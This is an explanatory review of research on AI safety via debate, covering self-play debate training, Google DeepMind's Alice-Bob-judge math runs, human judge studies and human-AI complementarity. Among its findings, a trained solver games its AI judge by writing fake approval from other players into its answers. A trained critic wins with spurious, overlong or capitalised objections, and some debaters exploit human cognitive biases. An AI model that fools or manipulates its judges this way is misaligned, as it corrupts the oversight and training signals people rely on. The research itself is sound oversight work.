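Some critics doubt that evidence from today's models could ever justify trusting debate with superintelligence. Even if refuting a lie is now easier than telling one, that might change once the debaters far surpass their judges. Rohin Shah and colleagues assume that AI abilities will not jump suddenly if computing power and research effort grow gradually, which would let researchers test their methods on each generation of models and correct mistakes along the way. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in December 2025, Shah likewise described overseeing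 superhuman systems as a problem researchers can work on now, step by step.

Irving helped invent debate but is less confident. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving predicted a sharp change as models pass human ability and noted that all the evidence so far comes from before that point. People can argue for hours, but the models' adversarial reasoning fails after a few turns. Irving said that no current method definitely works at scale, and that theory is one way to study a situation that experiments cannot yet reproduce.

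Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of attempts to build superintelligence, is even more pessimistic. He and Irving debated the subject at a conference in August 2026, and gustaf (2026) published the exchange in *Transcript*. Yudkowsky said that current human institutions, or anything close to them, probably could not align superintelligence, and Irving strongly disagreed.

Debate also works better for judging a finished answer than for supervising an AI agent that works for hours. Stopping the agent to debate each action would be slow. Developers could instead hold debates afterwards on a sample of its actions and use the verdicts for training or auditing. This would give the agent a reason to act well, but developers might discover serious harm too late to prevent it.

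A more basic objection is that the scheme assumes the honesty it is supposed to produce. In theory, the debaters do not need to care about the truth, because the rules make honesty a winning strategy for an AI that is only trying to win. However, many of the proofs do not show that honesty is the only winning strategy.

Debate needs a judge who aims at the truth. That is a reasonable assumption about a person, but developers would need AI judges for much of the training. They could use the previous generation of AI, if they had already aligned it. Critics reply that no current model is fully aligned, so each generation might inherit the faults of the last. Alignment could also improve from one generation to the next, since more capable models may be better at finding situations in which an AI would misbehave, and developers could train the next model on those.

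Even a proof that honesty always wins would not guarantee that training finds the honest strategy. Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues (2025) address this gap in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which describes work at the UK AI Security Institute. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. Hilton and colleagues argue that to get a sound training signal from debate, developers also need good human input, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and "exploration guarantees", or assurance that training tries enough strategies to find the good ones. Mathematics alone cannot provide good human input or show how well a real model explores, so researchers must also study actual training runs and human judges.

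## Debate used in training, and people as judges

Researchers have also trained debaters to win, and tested whether people make better judges than the AI models that usually stand in for them.

### A first gain from training

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) again used QuALITY stories that the judge could not see. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, debated copies of itself. During training, it wrote two versions of each speech and learned to favour the one that left the judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo, more confident in its side. The trained model beat its earlier version in 82.5% of debates, and the judge's accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge produced no similar gain in accuracy.

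After training, the debater quoted almost twice as much of the story as before. The trained consultant mostly repeated itself, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech had already appeared in its first. But rebuttal seems to have mattered little. Averaged over the course of training, the judge was right 68% of the time with one consultant, 77% with debate, and 75% when it read a case for each side, each written without seeing the other. Most of debate's advantage therefore came from letting the judge compare two sets of evidence.

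Arnesen and colleagues told each debater which answer to defend. They could measure whether the judge became more accurate, but not whether training on the verdicts would improve a model's own answers.

### Google DeepMind's training runs

In August 2026 Kenton and colleagues tested whether it would. They used competition mathematics, where a program can check the final answer, and trained one model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both roles:

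1. Alice reasons in private, then writes a solution.
2. Bob reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward, *r*, is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − *r*. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, she earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25.

The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was a smaller model that stayed the same throughout. It could solve about 67% of the problems itself, slightly more than Alice could at the start, but Alice soon overtook it.

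For comparison, the team trained one version with the judge but no critic, which is plain RLAIF, and another with the true answers as the reward. For all the other versions, the team used the true answers only to measure progress. The table gives the highest accuracy each version reached on problems outside its training set.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone (RLAIF) | 72.6% |
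| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Using true answers scored 4.7 points higher than using the judge alone. Debate gained 2.1 of those points, or about 45% of the gap. This share is approximate because the figure for true answers comes from a single run.

With the judge alone, accuracy began to fall soon after its peak while the reward kept rising, whereas with debate it levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there. This difference matters more than the 2 points. In mathematics a developer could stop training at the peak, but in open-ended research, or any other task without an answer key, the developer would see only the rising reward and might train well past the best version.

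The judge's verdicts also matched the true answers for much longer with a critic, whereas the match declined steadily without one. The researchers suspect that a more reliable judge kept Alice learning mathematics for longer before persuasion became the easier way to earn reward.

Without a critic, Alice learned to write the judge's approval into her own solutions. One problem was to count the possible orders for an afternoon's typing when a secretary, who types letters from the top of a pile, has finished the eighth of the day's nine letters by lunchtime. Alice answered 128, assuming that the ninth letter always comes first after lunch. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may already have typed the ninth letter, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon. Alice's solution also included made-up comments from the other players, such as "Bob can't find flaws", although this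 version of the training had no Bob. The judge accepted the answer. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of solutions contained this kind of impersonation. The judge's written assessments, meanwhile, shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

Debate training did not produce these impersonations. In one debate, Alice claimed to have found the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers. Bob objected that no three positive numbers could produce that value, and the judge rejected the solution.

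The comparison is weaker because the runs used different learning rates. To keep training stable with two players, the researchers cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, to a quarter of its usual value. Only about half of each batch of examples trained Alice to solve problems. Slower learning could delay reward hacking even without a critic. Kenton and colleagues report three baseline runs with different random seeds but none at the lower rate, so it is unclear how much of the stability came from debate.

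A test with a weaker judge offers some evidence that the arguments helped. The researchers switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. Its judgment was then least reliable without a critic, more reliable with one, and most reliable when Alice could also reply to the critique. With the reply, Alice was nearly as accurate as she had been under the stronger judge, where the extra round had made no difference. The speed of learning may also explain part of this result, because the longer debate left a smaller share of training for Alice's solutions.

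The team also told Alice to give convincing wrong answers. Training overrode this instruction with or without a critic, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win. This is a weak test, however, because a model that had acquired its own deceptive aims might behave differently.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

Debate moved some of the reward hacking from Alice to Bob. In early runs without a length limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer, Bob won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed. The judge favoured long arguments, and Bob also had the advantage of seeing Alice's solution before writing. The researchers therefore penalised critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. They think debate training without such restrictions will probably lead to a hacked judge.

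The limit did not make Bob honest. One version of the instructions told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but the reward for winning overrode this, and by late in training Bob rarely conceded. Bob sometimes identified real gaps, but at other times quibbled over the wording of the problem or used bold type and capital letters to insist that Alice had made a catastrophic mistake.

In their online account, Kenton and colleagues compare the ideal Bob to a defence lawyer, who argues the case as hard as possible regardless of the truth. They can tolerate some dishonesty from Bob because developers would use only Alice's first answer after training. But a false critique that wins still lowers the reward for a correct solution, and 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error.

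A more knowledgeable critic might not solve this. When the researchers used correct answers to train the critic, Bob, it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. It was much slower to learn how to convince the judge, and this may have been because the judge was too inconsistent or too hard to sway for Bob to learn from its verdicts.

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment on Qwen3-30B, in which debate made the solutions more accurate while the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. Qwen3-30B had nearly mastered its easier set of problems before training began, whereas Kenton and colleagues' model still had much room to improve in both roles. The experimenters had also shortened Qwen3-30B's private reasoning, which left it weaker. The Qwen3-30B experiment shows that rising accuracy does not prove that the judge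 is sound.

Whether the critic needs training is also unsettled. In Google DeepMind's preliminary runs, debate with a fixed critic did no better than plain RLAIF. But in a test the paper cites, which imitated training by selecting the best of many attempts, optimising the critic as well as the solver added little.

### People judging debates

Kenton and colleagues expect people to write the rules and audit the results when AI models judge the training debates. An auditor still has to be able to learn the truth from a debate.

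Carro and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with 507 people, most of whom judged debates by Claude Opus 4.5 on the same topics given to the AI judges described earlier. Participants in the debate condition chose between a true and a false statement, read one debate and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Accuracy did not really change among participants who questioned a single consultant instead (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

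The starting figure was low partly because the researchers balanced the groups so that about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. They wanted to see whether debate could correct such beliefs. The debate group also started 10 points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. Its final score was only modestly above the 50% that guessing would give.

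Combining several people's verdicts worked better. When the researchers grouped the judges and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy further.

Debate had mixed results with AI judges. When the researchers wrote a true or false belief into the judges' instructions, debate raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 50.3% to 60.1%. But debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% when it started with a false belief. It also lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5% without any planted belief. Developers would therefore have to test the particular model they plan to use as a judge.

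Rhetoric can sway human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used one of four rhetorical techniques: repeating an early impression, padding its case, arguing fallaciously or using jargon. That side accused the real culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others. On average, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself.

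The researchers had selected these debates for persuasiveness. They showed each manipulated debate to six AI judges and generated a new one unless the technique swayed at least one judge and pushed none the other way. The 8.6 points therefore overstate what an average piece of jargon or padding would do. Training selects arguments in a similar way, though, because it reinforces those that win over the judge. Liu and colleagues did not test debates in which both sides used the techniques, where the effects might partly cancel out.

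Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. That gap is much larger than the effect of rhetoric, but the study used only four stories and kept the same speaking order in every version of each story, so the gap may have arisen because two of the stories were harder.

The two studies are compatible. People learned something from Carro and colleagues' debaters, which had not been trained to win debates or told to exploit human biases. Liu and colleagues' debaters followed instructions to exploit those biases, and people were susceptible. Neither study tested people with a critic that, like Bob, had been trained to win.

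### Combining human and AI judgments

A person and another AI can both check an AI's work. If the two make different mistakes, which researchers call human-AI complementarity, a system that relied on each in the right cases could be more accurate than either alone. Google DeepMind researchers tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers, each to be marked as accurate or inaccurate.

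An AI fact-checker that searched the web was right about 87.7% of sentences, while the majority verdict of human raters was right about 80.6%. The AI checked each sentence 50 times, and the researchers used the share of checks that agreed as a measure of its confidence. On the 280 sentences where that share was 62% or less, the AI scored 60.5% and people scored 71.3%. Handing those sentences to people raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. The gain was small because those sentences were only 14.6% of the total.

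The researchers then gave people different parts of the AI's work to help them with the uncertain sentences. They counted people as over-relying on the AI if they did worse than unassisted raters when the AI was wrong. The table shows the effect of the main kinds of help.

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
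| Search results and selected evidence | Better | No clear change |
| The AI's verdict only | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | Better | Worse |
| Two full cases for opposite verdicts (debate) | No clear change | No clear change |

Only the search results with selected evidence significantly improved accuracy overall. They gave people evidence but let them draw their own conclusions. Debate avoided over-reliance but didn't help, perhaps because it produced twice as much text as any other kind of assistance and people ignored it. The AI also hadn't been trained to argue for both sides.

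The combined system reached 91.3% accuracy when people had evidence to help them with the uncertain sentences. Practice may explain part of that gain, because many participants may have taken part in earlier rounds. In a later round, the individual accuracy of unassisted people had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the evidence no longer helped them. Seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate.

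Rishub Jain, one of the study's two lead authors, has since left Google DeepMind and led a broader follow-up in October 2026. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including lies told by AI models, unsafe plans by AI agents and factual questions. A panel of three people was right on 62.5% of the items and Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. On 12.7% of all items, the panel was right and Claude was wrong, so choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would score 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%.

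That is an upper limit, and probably a generous one, because the researchers had chosen tasks that AI models found hard, and some of the people's correct answers may have been lucky guesses that no method could have picked out. Even so, people added more than a second AI did. A perfect choice between Claude's and Gemini's answers would have reached only 74.9% on the test items, while a perfect choice between either model's answers and people's would have reached at least 78.1%.

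Shi and colleagues tried two kinds of assistance. In one, Claude offered three possible answers with reasons. In the other, Gemini split the task into parts, filled in those it was confident about and left the rest to the person. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7% and 64.5%. But with Claude's help, people's accuracy on the items Claude got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, and with Gemini's help, their accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. People with assistance agreed with the AI more often when it was right and corrected it less often when it was wrong. The researchers did not test the evidence-only help that had worked in 2025.

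They also tried to predict which answer to trust, mostly from how confident the person and the AI were. Across 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and type of assistance, the best rule for each scored on average 0.3 points lower than always using whichever of the two was more accurate overall. Confidence was too weak a guide because, given one right and one wrong answer from Claude, its stated confidence would be higher for the right one only about 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. In the 2025 study, the fact-checker's doubts had been a fairly reliable sign of its errors, but if people check only the answers an AI doubts, they never see the mistakes it makes with confidence.
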